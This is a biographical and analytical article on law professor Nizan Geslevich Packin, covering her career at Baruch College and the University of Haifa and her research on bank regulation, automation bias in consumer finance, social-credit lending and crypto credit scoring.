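# Nizan Geslevich Packin: Career and Work of a Law Professor at Baruch College

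## Who is Nizan Geslevich Packin, and what posts has she held?

Nizan Geslevich Packin is a professor of law who works on financial regulation, consumer protection and technology policy. She holds posts at the Zicklin School of Business in New York and the University of Haifa's Faculty of Law in Israel. Zicklin is the business school of Baruch College, a college of the City University of New York (CUNY), the city's public university system. Before she became an academic, she spent six years in the corporate bankruptcy group of a large New York law firm.

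Much of her writing concerns fintech, or financial services such as payment apps and online loans that are delivered through new technology, often by firms that are not banks. She repeatedly discusses the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency Congress created in 2010, after the financial crisis, to oversee consumer financial products. Baruch College lists a submission on the use of new kinds of data in lending that she and Yafit Lev-Aretz, now a colleague in her department, sent to the CFPB in May 2017. She has also advised regulators in the United States and Israel on open banking, the rules that let customers have their bank share their account data with other firms. Readers outside universities are most likely to know her from her Forbes column.

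### From Haifa to Columbia

Packin studied law and economics at the same time at the University of Haifa and finished both bachelor's degrees in 2005. Law is an undergraduate subject in Israel, so she didn't need an earlier degree to study it. She had also considered medical school but wanted something practical that would take less time, she told the American Society of the University of Haifa in a March 2024 interview (ASUH, 2024). As a student, she interned at an Israeli law firm and worked as a researcher and teaching assistant in the law faculty, according to *Nizan Packin*, an alumni profile from the University of Pennsylvania Law School.

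While studying at Haifa, she took part in a programme on law and communications at Oxford and, in her last year, spent an exchange semester at Cardozo Law School in New York. At Cardozo she studied federal and state regulation in English, and she told ASUH that the semester showed her she could practise law outside Israel.

From there she went straight to Israel's Supreme Court as a law clerk to Justice Salim Joubran. Law clerks research points of law and help judges prepare decisions. Joubran was the first Arab citizen of Israel to hold a permanent seat on the court. He died in March 2024, and later that month Packin described him as one of her main mentors. Almost all the other clerks she met there planned to take a master's degree in the United States, and many hoped to go on to a doctorate and a university post. She later followed that route herself, with a long period of legal practice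 in the middle.

Columbia and New York University both admitted her to the LLM, a one-year master's degree in law that many foreign-trained lawyers take before working in the United States. She chose Columbia, where she had a merit scholarship, and graduated in 2007. Baruch College says "her law degree" is from Columbia. American readers might take that to mean the JD, the three-year degree most US lawyers hold, but her first law degree is the Israeli one.

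During her year at Columbia, she interned at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law. She also did a student externship in the chambers of Judge Jack B. Weinstein. Weinstein sat on the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York, in Brooklyn, and had taught at Columbia for many years.

### Restructuring practice and the doctorate

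After taking the New York bar exam, Packin joined Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom as an associate in its Corporate Restructuring group. According to an older profile from the University of Haifa's cyber law centre, she was also in the firm's Banking group and worked on complex Chapter 11 cases, international business transactions and credit facilities (standing agreements that let a company borrow up to a set limit).

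Chapter 11 is the part of the US Bankruptcy Code that lets a company in financial trouble keep operating while it settles with its creditors. The case usually begins when the company files a petition in a bankruptcy court. From that moment, an automatic stay bars most creditors from suing the company, seizing its property or collecting old debts. The managers normally remain in charge under the court's supervision. They can borrow money to keep the business going, and the court may let the new lender be repaid before older ones.

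The company then proposes a plan, which might pay some debts in full and others in part, give certain creditors shares instead of cash, and sell a division. Creditors vote in classes, grouped by the kind of claim they hold. A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors who vote are in favor and they hold at least two-thirds of the total amount owed to those voting. The judge checks the plan against the statute's tests and can, under certain conditions, impose it on a class that voted against it.

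A restructuring lawyer may represent the company or its creditors. The company's lawyer prepares the petition, arranges the new loan, drafts the plan and defends it in court. A lawyer for a bank or a bondholder tests the company's figures, objects to terms that favour someone else and presses for a larger share. Most of this is negotiation, and everyone involved knows that the alternative is a liquidation that may leave them all with less. Lawyers who do this work learn what happens to lenders and customers when a firm fails, a question Packin examined for banks in her early academic articles.

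She also did unpaid legal work in these years. New York's state courts gave her a pro bono award under their Access to Justice Program, which University of Pennsylvania Law School dates to 2008–2012. In 2011 she received the Safe Haven Award from Immigration Equality, which gives legal help to LGBTQ and HIV-positive immigrants. The Pennsylvania profile lists immigration law and health law among her interests, along with insolvency and the regulation of financial institutions. Her first listed article, from 2011, was about infertility treatment and US health care reform. She has since published almost entirely on finance, business law and technology.

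In May 2014 the University of Pennsylvania awarded her an SJD (Doctor of Juridical Science), a research doctorate in law. Few American law professors hold one, since their usual qualification is the JD, but it is a common route into teaching for lawyers who trained abroad. Her supervisor was David Skeel, a bankruptcy scholar whom she described to ASUH as one of the global leaders in financial restructuring. The doctorate must have overlapped with her other work, since six years at Skadden, counted from her graduation in 2007, run to 2013, and she was teaching at Zicklin by that autumn.

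### Zicklin since 2013

Zicklin is a business school, and most students in its small law department are heading for careers in business. Zicklin School of Business' *Department of Law* lists 15 members, including Packin as Professor of Law and Lev-Aretz as an associate professor. An undated author page, Employee Benefit News' *Nizan Geslevich Packin*, lists Packin's earlier rank of associate professor.

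Baruch College lists 39 classes under her name between autumn 2013 and spring 2025, and 19 of them are Fundamentals of Business Law, the department's introductory course. In her first semester she taught only that course, in three sections. She has also taught the law of business organisations, an intensive survey course in law, and an honours seminar on New York in the twenty-first century.

The course closest to her research is Financial Regulation of Emerging Technologies, which she developed as a special topic in March 2016. It appears under its own name in spring 2019, 2020 and 2021, and again in 2024 and 2025 with the kind of number Baruch uses for graduate classes. She had also developed a course on corporate governance law in September 2013, within weeks of arriving.

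She received a teaching award from Baruch's law department in 2018, a faculty excellence and achievement award from the college in 2019, and a teaching innovation award from Zicklin in November 2023. Her profile lists one completed grant, $3,500 from a CUNY research programme for work on social credit in 2016–17. It also lists an ISF grant of July 2024, presumably from the Israel Science Foundation, which would fit her Haifa post better than her New York one.

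She has served on college committees for curriculum, hiring and assessment, and was secretary of the Zicklin faculty until August 2016. She has also judged CUNY's startup competition, mentored its entrants and advised a student venture capital club. Her research on startups includes work on people who attend board meetings without a vote.

Outside Baruch, she has worked for the *American Business Law Journal* since September 2014, first listed as a reviewer and now as an editor. She has been treasurer of the Mid-Atlantic Academy of Legal Studies in Business, a regional association for business school law teachers, since January 2021. In September 2024 she joined the executive committee of the Association of American Law Schools' financial regulation section. Baruch College also lists her as an observer at the United Nations office that works on international trade law since April 2014.

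### The post at Haifa

Packin kept her post at Baruch when she joined the University of Haifa's law faculty. Haifa says she joined "after almost a decade" on the faculty at CUNY, which would be about 2022, counting from 2013. That wording could suggest that she had left New York, but Baruch still lists her as a professor, with two courses in spring 2025. In March 2024, she told ASUH that she had been at CUNY for a decade and "in the last few years also" at Haifa.

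She most likely added the second post and kept the first, which is consistent with her teaching schedule in New York. She taught at Baruch in all but two semesters between autumn 2013 and spring 2022, and then in four of the next six, with nothing listed for spring 2023 or autumn 2024. Baruch gives no reason for the gaps, and sabbaticals or research leave could also explain them.

Her title at Haifa has also changed. American Banker's *Nizan Geslevich Packin* lists her as a professor at Baruch and a senior lecturer at Haifa. In Israeli universities a senior lecturer ranks below an associate professor, so for a time she held a higher rank in New York than in Haifa. The page is undated, but she wrote for American Banker in August 2023, and the description would fit that year. Haifa now calls her "Prof." throughout, including in the law faculty's own list, *Full-Time Faculty*. Her Hebrew profile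 at Haifa describes her as a member of the senior faculty, but in Israel that term covers all regular academic staff, including senior lecturers, so it does not show when she was promoted.

The latest dated evidence of her Baruch post is her spring 2025 teaching. For Haifa, it is the university research portal's entry for Packin, Kliger and colleagues' *Hooked and Hustled* (2025), an article published that September on trading apps that borrow techniques from gambling. One of its co-authors, Amnon Reichman, is also on the Haifa law faculty. IUCC's *Geslevich Packin Nizan*, a page on a separate Israeli research portal, charts her research activity from 2011 to 2026.

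At Haifa she is also deputy director of the Center for Cyber Law and Policy, according to University of Haifa's *Prof. Nitzan Geslevich Packin*, which spells her first name differently. The centre began with an award from Israel's National Cyber Bureau, which chose the university to lead new research on cyber matters, law and policy. Its founding director was Niva Elkin-Koren, a former dean of the law faculty who studies innovation policy and big data, according to University of Haifa's *At the Intersection of Law, National Security, Civil Liberties & Technology*. Packin was connected with the centre before she became a professor at Haifa. The centre's earlier profile of her lists her under Baruch College, as an outside affiliate.

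In 2024 she co-taught a course on technology and the law at Haifa's law faculty with professors from Bocconi University in Milan and the University of Ottawa. Seven students from Bocconi and ten from Ottawa joined the Haifa group, and the syllabus included AI policy and regulation. The programme had been running in the faculty for about fifteen years.

### Visiting posts and memberships

Packin's shorter appointments have been more in communication and cyber policy than in banking. In 2015, a year after earning her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, she was a visiting researcher at the university's Annenberg School for Communication. Baruch College lists a 2016 research fellowship with the Minerva Center's cyber initiative. In 2020–2021 she was a researcher in a cyber policy forum at Yale Law School's Center for Global Legal Challenges.

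She has also been a visiting academic at Goethe University in Frankfurt and has taught technology policy at New York University. The University of Haifa describes her New York University position as that of an external lecturer, which is not a permanent post. Neither Baruch nor Haifa says when she held it.

The University of Milan's Information Society Law Center (ISLC) made her a fellow for 2023–2025. Its profile, *Nizan Geslevich Packin*, lists her as a professor at both Zicklin and Haifa and does not indicate that one post had replaced the other.

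She is a member of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), an international network of researchers who study how companies are run and who controls them. According to her ECGI biography, she has advised government regulators and co-founded a nonprofit organisation, which it does not name. The biography also lists her current fields, including AI law, blockchain technology, financial regulation and business law. Pennsylvania's profile of her, written after her doctorate in 2014, included neither AI nor blockchain.

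## How did her research move from banks to fintech and AI?

Packin first wrote about bank regulation and moved towards technology from about 2015, though she continued to write about banks. She told ASUH that she "gravitated more toward technology and the law" as new technologies came to shape more of people's lives, and that finance had changed since the crisis of 2007–8. The talks listed on her Baruch College profile show the same shift. Every titled talk from 2014 concerns very large banks, and the first on big data was in March 2015.

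The articles she wrote alone also show a continuity she didn't mention. In her work on banking, she asked which firms are too important to fail and whether law can correct the predictable mistakes people make about risk. She later asked both questions about technology companies and their customers.

### Very large banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that also created the CFPB, requires the largest banks to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly, without a public rescue or causing other firms to fail. It covers, for example, which subsidiaries owe which debts, which businesses a buyer might want and how customers would keep access to their money. The Federal Reserve and the agency that insures bank deposits review the plans. If they reject one and the bank doesn't fix it, they can demand more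 capital, limit the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses.

Packin argued against the living-will requirement in *The Case Against the Dodd-Frank Act's Living Wills* (2013), one of the earliest articles on the University of Haifa's list. The subject suited her because she had recently left restructuring practice, and a living will is more or less a bankruptcy plan that a company writes while it is healthy. A known weakness of such plans is that banks write them in calm conditions, but in a real crisis the likely buyers of a bank's businesses may be in trouble too.

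Her other article of that year, *It's (Not) All About the Money* (2013), applied behavioural economics to risk management in financial firms. Much of the debate after the crisis was about bonuses, on the theory that bankers gamble when they keep the winnings and others bear the losses. Behavioural economics adds another cause, which is that traders may sincerely underrate a danger, and changing their pay may not fix that. In *Consumer Finance and AI*, Packin (2020) quoted the 2013 article's proposal to "debias" people by designing legal rules that act directly on errors of judgement. Such a rule might require a trading desk to write down how a position could go wrong before taking it.

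*Breaking Bad* (2014) dealt with large banks that escape prosecution, described in its subtitle as "Not Guilty As Not Charged". In December 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering and paid $1.9 billion under an agreement that deferred prosecution. Three months later the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them hard to prosecute. A bank can lose its licence if it is convicted of a crime, and prosecutors worried about the effect on the economy. *Supersize Them?* (2015) examined the subsidies that very large banks receive from taxpayers. These need not be payments, since lenders charge such a bank less when they expect the government to back it.

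### Too big to fail, outside banking

People call a firm "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that they expect the government to rescue it. In *Too-Big-To-Fail 2.0?*, Packin (2018) applied the idea to digital service providers. Her reason, given in a summary for an Oxford law blog, was that information systems have made the economy more efficient and also made society dependent on them (Packin, 2017).

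Packin modeled her proposal "to a limited extent" on the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets a council of regulators designate a nonbank financial company as systemically important and so bring it under Federal Reserve supervision. She proposed criteria for designating companies as "Critical Service Providers" in a similar way. These companies would have to manage their risks more carefully and would face some supervision, designed jointly by government and industry. They would then bear more of the cost of the risks they create.

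The analogy between banks and technology firms fits the danger better than the remedy. Trouble can spread from a technology firm to its customers much as it spreads between banks. But a failing bank usually needs money, which a government can lend, while a data centre under attack needs working systems. Supervision beforehand therefore matters more for technology firms than any promise of rescue, and Packin emphasised supervision. Other scholars later made a similar case. Oxford Law Blogs' *Systemically Important Technology* (2022) points out that important technology firms have already disappeared for short periods because of hacks, outages and bankruptcies.

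### The "technology judgment rule"

RegTech is technology that firms or regulators use to carry out or check compliance with rules. In *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule*, Packin (2018) attributes the demand for it partly to cost. The six largest US banks spent $70.2 billion on compliance in 2013, about twice as much as in 2007. Automation could reduce that spending and give regulators a more detailed view of risk. She argues that it has been slow to arrive partly because each bank works out what is cheapest for itself and has little reason to develop a system for the whole industry.

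Her title echoes the business judgment rule, a doctrine of American company law. When shareholders sue directors over a decision that turned out badly, the court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise. The rule normally protects a board that studied a merger carefully and got it wrong, but it may not protect one that approved the merger in an afternoon without reading the papers.

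In the section headed "Technology Judgment Rule", Packin warns that automated compliance can crowd out human judgement. The section doesn't set out a matching test for decisions that software makes, and it doesn't mention the older doctrine. Packin relies here on the law professor Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code. Suppose a regulator tells banks to treat customers fairly. A programmer needs something a machine can check, perhaps a limit on complaints per thousand accounts, so the broad principle becomes a narrow rule that no lawmaker wrote. The bank's managers may not fully understand the change, and outsiders can't see it because the code is private.

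She doesn't explicitly make the connection to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors because directors are supposed to have weighed the decision. That reason for deference looks weaker if the decision came from a program that nobody on the board could explain.

Packin also separates compliance from ethics. A bank can obey every rule and still treat people badly, and some companies build what she calls "anti-RegTech", technology designed to frustrate regulators. She asks for more openness about the systems, lawmakers with more technical knowledge, closer cooperation between regulators and industry, and a place for human judgement. These aims are sensible, but they leave open whom a court should hold responsible when compliance software gets the law wrong.

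### The death of second opinions

In *Consumer Finance and AI*, she moved from studying how banks use software to studying how customers use it. The article is about automation bias, the habit of following a computer's recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. She had been working on it for some time, and Baruch College lists seven talks in 2018 under its earlier title, "In Big Data Algorithms We Trust".

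Packin says that in most cases, and especially in consumer finance, algorithms are accurate enough that relying on them is rational as well as convenient. She sees a problem when people come to believe that an algorithm is a superior authority, because once they see its result as close to scientific fact, asking someone else seems pointless. She uses the sociologist Gil Eyal's distinction between experts, who hold credentials and belong to professions, and expertise, which is the ability to do a task better and faster. A program can have expertise without being an expert. Human experts in finance are also at a disadvantage because surveys show much less trust in bankers and business executives than in nurses and doctors. For that reason, she accepts that deference to algorithms may be weaker in medicine.

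To test this, she surveyed 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent imagined investing either 15% or 60% of their savings on the recommendation of "a reputable stockbroker" or "a reputable online automated investment advisor". They then rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that they had got the best recommendation possible. Those with the automated adviser were more confident at both levels. Age, gender, class, race, education and political views made no significant difference.

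She then told them that the investment had fallen by 30% and asked how likely they were to use the same service again. The automated adviser was still rated higher. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 14 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0014).

The result supports a narrower claim than the article's title suggests. Nobody in the survey had the chance to seek a second opinion, so Packin inferred the effect on second opinions from measures of confidence and loyalty. In her discussion, she stresses that the differences are statistically significant but doesn't say how large they are. She acknowledges that people who earn money on Mechanical Turk may be more willing than most people to trust an algorithm. The wording may also have affected the answers, since many people associate "stockbroker," but not "advisor," with sales.

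### What a saver could lose

A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends or manages investments with little or no human involvement. Packin wrote in the consumer publication Bottom Line that these services had attracted 45 million investors by late 2019. A saver with $50,000 might sign up for one and fill in a questionnaire that includes a question about the largest loss she could bear in a year. Suppose the service then recommends putting 60%, or $30,000, into shares. If the shares fall by 30%, she loses $9,000. She would have lost $2,250 if the service had recommended putting 15% into shares.

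The saver's answers may be less reliable than they look. *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs* (2026) tested the same question about losses and found that reversing the order of the possible answers changes what people choose. The effect holds for real investors and extends to their actual investment decisions. The saver sees only the final percentage and isn't told that it depended partly on the order of the answers.

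The saver could check the recommendation with a second robo-adviser. If that one uses a similar questionnaire and similar market forecasts, it will probably give similar advice, and she will learn very little. Packin opens her article with a traveller who has the same problem. He or she checks the Waze navigation app against Google Maps without realising that Google owns Waze and has combined the two. The taxi driver, who has just come from the station and knows that a closed street is about to reopen, has information that neither app has. For the saver, a useful second opinion might come from a service that also considers her debts and when she will need the money. If it recommended 30%, the same fall would cost her $4,500, and the difference between the two recommendations would give her a reason to ask what assumptions each was based on.

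The example also shows a difficulty with Packin's follow-up question. A 30% fall doesn't prove the advice was bad, because good advice can lose money in a bad market. A saver who goes back to the same service may be showing blind faith, or she may understand that shares can fall.

Some of the harm Packin describes is financial. She cites CFPB research finding that failing to compare mortgages costs the average home buyer about $300 a year. Before 2008, lenders paid brokers to steer buyers toward more expensive loans, and a recommendation program could do the same without the buyer noticing. Algorithms can also discriminate, for example by using zip codes as a proxy for race. American law sometimes lets people challenge a practice that harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. She expects such claims to be hard to win against software that keeps changing, because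 the claimant must identify a particular policy and show that it caused the disparity.

She also fears for creativity, critical thinking and the feeling of free choice, though this part of her argument is less persuasive. She wants people to keep trying against the odds, as startup founders do, and cites research on why people like long shots as part of her case. But that research found that gamblers bet too much on unlikely horses, which gives someone investing a pension a reason to listen to the algorithm.

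### Her remedy and the case against it

The obvious safeguard is a human reviewer, and the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Packin doubts that human review will help much, because the reviewer has already seen the computer's answer. She compares reviewers to jurors whom a judge has told to disregard inadmissible evidence, which research suggests they find very hard to do. A second algorithm, built on different data and assumptions, might be more independent than a person reviewing the first one's output.

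She would therefore require automated advisers to show users, as far as possible, the data and assumptions behind a result and the alternatives to it. Outside auditors would examine the systems, perhaps with rewards for anyone who finds a fault. Users would see a "second opinion warning" that another algorithm might produce a different answer. Software could also search for alternatives on the user's behalf, an idea she takes partly from Niva Elkin-Koren, of Haifa's cyber law centre, and Michal Gal.

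The warnings could vary from person to person. Packin borrows the idea of the "hypernudge" from the legal scholar Karen Yeung. Unlike a fixed nudge, such as a default setting, a hypernudge uses personal data to keep adjusting what each user sees. People who follow recommendations passively would get more prompting than sceptics. This applies the 2013 article's idea of debiasing to consumers instead of bankers, and Packin cites that article in support. But it fits badly with her concern for free choice, because a system that tracks people's habits in order to steer them, often without their noticing, is much like what she is worried about.

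The most serious objection is that many people trust algorithms too little. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when its forecasts beat their own. Packin replies that this research looked at a very specific situation, in which participants chose between an algorithm and themselves, while hers considered an algorithm or a professional. That is a fair answer to those experiments, but evidence from real investors is harder to dismiss. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2023) used data from a service that combines automated portfolios with human contact. They describe clients who dislike dealing with an algorithm and doubt its ability, and they find that contact with a person can ease both problems.

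Americans also say they are wary of AI in finance. In a national survey by Consumer Reports (2026), fewer than one in ten said they completely trust financial companies to use AI responsibly, and 38% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. These results make it hard to believe that most people treat algorithms as an unquestionable authority. They don't directly contradict Packin's survey, since people can distrust a robo-adviser but distrust a stockbroker more.

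If both kinds of mistake are common, a warning that reduces one may increase the other. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three randomised experiments on people making decisions with AI assistance. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed bad AI advice less often, but they also rejected good advice more often. A warning on every screen would probably affect savers in the same way. Warning only those who defer too readily might avoid the problem, but a service would need to identify them reliably, and Packin doesn't show how it would.

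### Data, disability and children

She was still writing about banks. *In Too-Big-To-Fail We Trust*, on banking ethics during the pandemic, also came out in 2020. But the articles that followed were mostly about how digital finance affects its users.

*Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* (2021) is about data aggregators, the companies that collect people's account information from banks and pass it to budgeting, payment and lending apps. Some use a direct connection that the bank provides. Others ask customers for their bank passwords, then log in as them and copy the data. Customers get a useful app but may not know which company holds their data or who would pay if it leaked. Baruch College lists ten talks on the article between June 2019 and April 2021, more than for any of her other solo work.

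In American law, Section 1033 of Dodd-Frank, the Act that also requires living wills, gives consumers a right to their financial data, subject to rules from the CFPB. The bureau did not finish its main rule until October 2024. The rule required banks to share the data free of charge with the customer and with firms the customer authorises. Banking groups sued at once. In 2025 the bureau began to reconsider the rule, including the ban on fees, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the rule in the meantime. At the end of 2025, the rule was still formally in place but had no practical force.

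In the subtitle of her 2021 article, *Disability Discrimination Using AI Systems*, she asks whether "we" can "disable digital bias". She had already raised the subject in her articles on RegTech and on second opinions. Both cite the political scientist Langdon Winner, who observed that designers shut disabled people out more often through long neglect than on purpose. Software can also exclude people unintentionally. For instance, a hiring program that scores video interviews may give a lower score to someone whose speech or facial movements differ from those in its training data.

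*Financial Inclusion Gone Wrong* (2023) is about children who trade shares and crypto assets. Financial inclusion means bringing excluded people into the financial system, and regulators usually treat it as good. In the title of an earlier book chapter, Packin called children's trading "the wrong kind" of inclusion. The remedies in her earlier work suit children less well, since a warning or a second opinion assumes a user who can weigh it. When she spoke to ASUH about the limits of disclosure, she singled out minors as users with limited capacity and called the gamification of money dangerous.

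This is her latest solo article in the publication lists of Baruch and the University of Haifa, which run to 2024. Baruch also lists her as the sole author of a 2024 article on crypto credit scores, but Haifa names Lev-Aretz as co-author.

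## What has she written with Yafit Lev-Aretz and other co-authors?

Packin wrote that 2024 *Cardozo Law Review* article with Yafit Lev-Aretz. The two have written five articles and four book chapters together since 2016, more than Packin has written with anyone else. Most of that work is about what lenders may consider when deciding whom to lend to.

When their first articles came out, Lev-Aretz was a fellow at New York University's Information Law Institute and Packin was an assistant professor at Baruch. Lev-Aretz later joined Packin's department, where she has been promoted from assistant to associate professor since early 2024.

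### Technology companies and social credit

Baruch College lists two versions of Packin and Lev-Aretz's first project, *Big Data and Social Netbanks* (2016): a law review article and a shorter piece for computer scientists. Both are about technology companies that take on the work of banks. Banks have data on a customer's balances and payments, and social networks have data on who her friends are and what she writes to them. Facebook obtained a patent in 2015 on ranking borrowers by their social connections, and some commentators thought the company could soon issue credit on its own.

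Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz's second project that year, *On Social Credit and the Right to Be Unnetworked*, dealt with the scoring itself. It uses "social credit" for the practice of judging a borrower partly from her online social life, which is unrelated to the Chinese government's schemes of the same name. An applicant gives a lender access to her accounts in return for the chance of a better interest rate. The lender's software then checks details such as how many contacts she has, how often she writes to them, which photos name her and how her friends manage their debts. These lenders argue that people are more likely to repay if their friends do.

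The authors accept that this may be accurate, and that it could help people whom ordinary scoring leaves out. They cite a 2015 CFPB estimate that 26 million American adults had no credit record and 19.4 million had records that couldn't be scored. (In June 2025 the bureau corrected the first figure to roughly half.) They object to what people will do once they know lenders are watching.

They expect people to react in four ways. Some, mostly wealthy, will ignore the system and pay a little more for their privacy. Others will tidy their profiles, drop friends who look like bad risks and avoid making new ones. A third group will do nothing because they are passive or don't understand how the scoring works, and their scores will fall. The last group will leave social networks to hide a poor record, and lenders may then assume the worst about them.

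The second reaction worries the authors most. If enough people drop their poorer friends, online circles will become divided by wealth, and offline ones may too. Poorer people would lose contacts who might have told them about a job. Loan applicants' friends also lose some privacy, although they never applied for a loan themselves or agreed to let a lender examine them.

### What the law missed, and the right they proposed

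Two American statutes provide most of the rules in this field. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see their credit reports and dispute mistakes, and it bars most negative information from those reports after seven years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age.

Neither the right to dispute errors nor the seven-year limit fits social credit well. A borrower can dispute a false entry, but if the entry is a true fact about a friend, she has nothing to correct. The seven-year limit doesn't help much either, because users can already delete old posts and contacts whenever they like. Geslevich Packin and Lev-Aretz point out that social credit makes users feel almost obliged to do so.

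The equal-credit law has a different weakness. Friendships often follow racial lines, so a program that never receives an applicant's race may still infer it from her contacts. She could bring a disparate-impact claim, which needs no proof of intent, but she would probably need the source code and the programmers' records, which lenders protect as trade secrets. Such claims may become even harder to bring, since in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its equal-credit rules.

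The "right to be unnetworked" is their answer. A lender could not use social information to assess a borrower, with five exceptions:

- A friend or relative has agreed to guarantee the loan.
- Another law requires the lender to use the information.
- The lender runs a special programme, under a written plan, for people with little or no credit history.
- The lender needs the information to prevent or detect fraud.
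- The borrower formally asks the lender to consider it, in which case it may help her application but can't hurt it.

A lender that only received such information, without asking for it, would not break the rule. Information about the borrower's contacts would get stronger protection, and a lender could never use it separately from information about the borrower.

Their model is the law on medical records. A lender would profit from knowing that an applicant was terminally ill, but Congress largely forbade lenders to use medical information, and in 2008 it restricted the use of genetic information by health insurers and employers. These laws are a good precedent for rejecting accurate data on moral grounds. But the third exception weakens the parallel, because it would leave immigrants, young adults and poor people as the main groups whose friendships lenders could still examine. The authors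 accept this because these groups also have the most to gain from a new way to show that they are reliable.

The fifth exception has a more serious problem. Suppose 100 people apply for loans and ten of them will default. Fifty have impressive friends and ask the lender to take those friends into account, and only two of those fifty default. The other fifty include the remaining eight defaulters, so their default rate is 16%, compared with 10% for the whole group. The article says that lenders would draw no negative inference about people who stay out. But a lender doesn't have to infer anything about an individual. It can raise its standard rate and give discounts to those who ask, which soon gives everyone a reason to ask. The article itself describes how disclosure by some people puts pressure on the rest.

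Their May 2017 submission to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had requested comments, was on "the Risks of Social Credit", according to Baruch College. The bureau was more interested in experimentation than in a ban. That September it told Upstart, an online lender that considers applicants' education and employment, that it had no present intention of taking action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

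### How a blockchain makes a credit score

The two returned to credit scoring in 2024 with a pair of articles on decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep synchronized. Users hold their assets in wallets, which appear on the record as strings of characters without names.

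Packin and Lev-Aretz's *Crypto-Native Credit Score* (2024) examines scores that rely only on blockchain data. Their other article, *Decentralized credit scoring* (2024), covers hybrid scores that add outside information such as credit reports and social media. Both kinds of score pass through roughly the same stages, and things can go wrong at each one.

A borrower connects one or more wallets to a scoring service, which reads their history. Spectral, one of the companies in the Cardozo article, considered past loans, forced sales of collateral, the age of the wallet and the margin of safety the borrower had kept. Other services also look at games, digital collectibles and votes in online organisations. Because the borrower chooses which wallets to connect, someone who defaulted from one wallet can leave it out, or open a new one and apply again. Ten years of rent paid in dollars does not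 help a borrower's score, because those payments don't appear on a blockchain.

A program on a blockchain can't look up a price or a credit report itself, so it depends on an "oracle", a service that fetches outside data and passes it on. A hybrid score might import a conventional rating this way. Future Nexus' *TransUnion, Spring Labs, Quadrata bring off-chain credit scores to DeFi* reports on one such project, involving one of the three big American credit bureaus. Any mistake or bias in the original rating then carries over into the hybrid score. The oracle can also add mistakes if it uses a poor source or delivers a figure late.

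A statistical model, often using machine learning, turns all this into a number. If the model's training data came mostly from experienced crypto traders, the number may be inaccurate for everyone else, and outsiders will find it hard to see why.

The loan runs on a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It holds money that lenders have pooled, checks the score, releases the loan and tracks the value of the collateral. Developers sometimes upgrade these contracts, and an upgrade can introduce a new error or change how the system treats borrowers whose behavior hasn't changed. A smart contract acts on whatever data it receives, including an absurd result that a bank clerk might question. In November 2020, a brief jump in one exchange's price for a digital dollar reached the lending service Compound through its oracle, and the software sold more than $80 million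 of borrowers' collateral.

### Borrowing $100 against $150

DeFi lenders usually don't know who their borrowers are and can't pursue them, so they ask for collateral worth more than the loan. For example, a borrower might have to lock up $150 of crypto to borrow $100. If she disappears, the contract keeps the crypto and the lenders lose nothing.

This is an odd kind of credit, since anyone with $150 to spare could spend $100 of it instead of borrowing. It suits investors who want cash without selling their crypto, but it does little for a household that needs money and has nothing to pledge. Crypto credit scores were supposed to fix this by letting people with good records borrow against less collateral.

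Packin and Lev-Aretz argue that newcomers can be trapped into buying volatile assets and borrowing money they may not need to build a good record. Scoring services recommend borrowing on the blockchain and repaying, but newcomers can only get loans that require collateral worth more than the loan. They have to take these loans to qualify for better ones later. Some services had an even more direct interest in what users bought. Telefy, which both scored borrowers and lent to them, promised higher scores to users who held its own coin.

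If the newcomer's $150 of crypto falls to $125 and the contract's rules then require a sale, the contract sells enough to recover the $100 loan and a $5 penalty, and returns the remaining $20. Leaving interest aside, she now has $120, including the $100 she borrowed. The loan accounts for only $5 of her $30 loss. The other $25 comes from the fall in the price of an asset she bought to build a credit score.

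The authors think this could amount to predatory lending, which includes loans likely to do borrowers serious net harm as well as loans that involve deception or hidden terms. They add that Black and Hispanic Americans, whom banks have often excluded, made up a disproportionate share of crypto investors and were a target of crypto advertising. Secured credit cards also require a deposit from people who want to build a credit history, but that deposit is in dollars and keeps its value.

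Their evidence of actual harm is weaker. The losses they describe came mainly from the collapse of centralized companies such as FTX and Celsius, which held customers' assets and often misled them. Those losses show who tends to get hurt in crypto, but not that anyone lost money by chasing a score. The market for these scores also stayed small. One of the lenders in the article had closed before publication, and according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, Spectral turned to AI agents in 2024.

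The legal analysis has held up better. The main lending and equal-credit statutes apply to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and a program that runs by itself may be neither. The credit-reporting law protects individuals, but a crypto score is attached to a wallet. The law probably covers a service that sells scores to other lenders, but perhaps not one that scores only its own borrowers.

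They would give the job to the CFPB, because the Dodd-Frank Act's definition of a "person" ends with a catch-all for any "other entity". That wording may give the bureau authority, but the bureau would still need someone to carry out its orders, and they admit that finding a responsible party is hard. The bureau is also a weaker candidate than it was in 2024, because the Trump administration has been trying to shrink it since February 2025.

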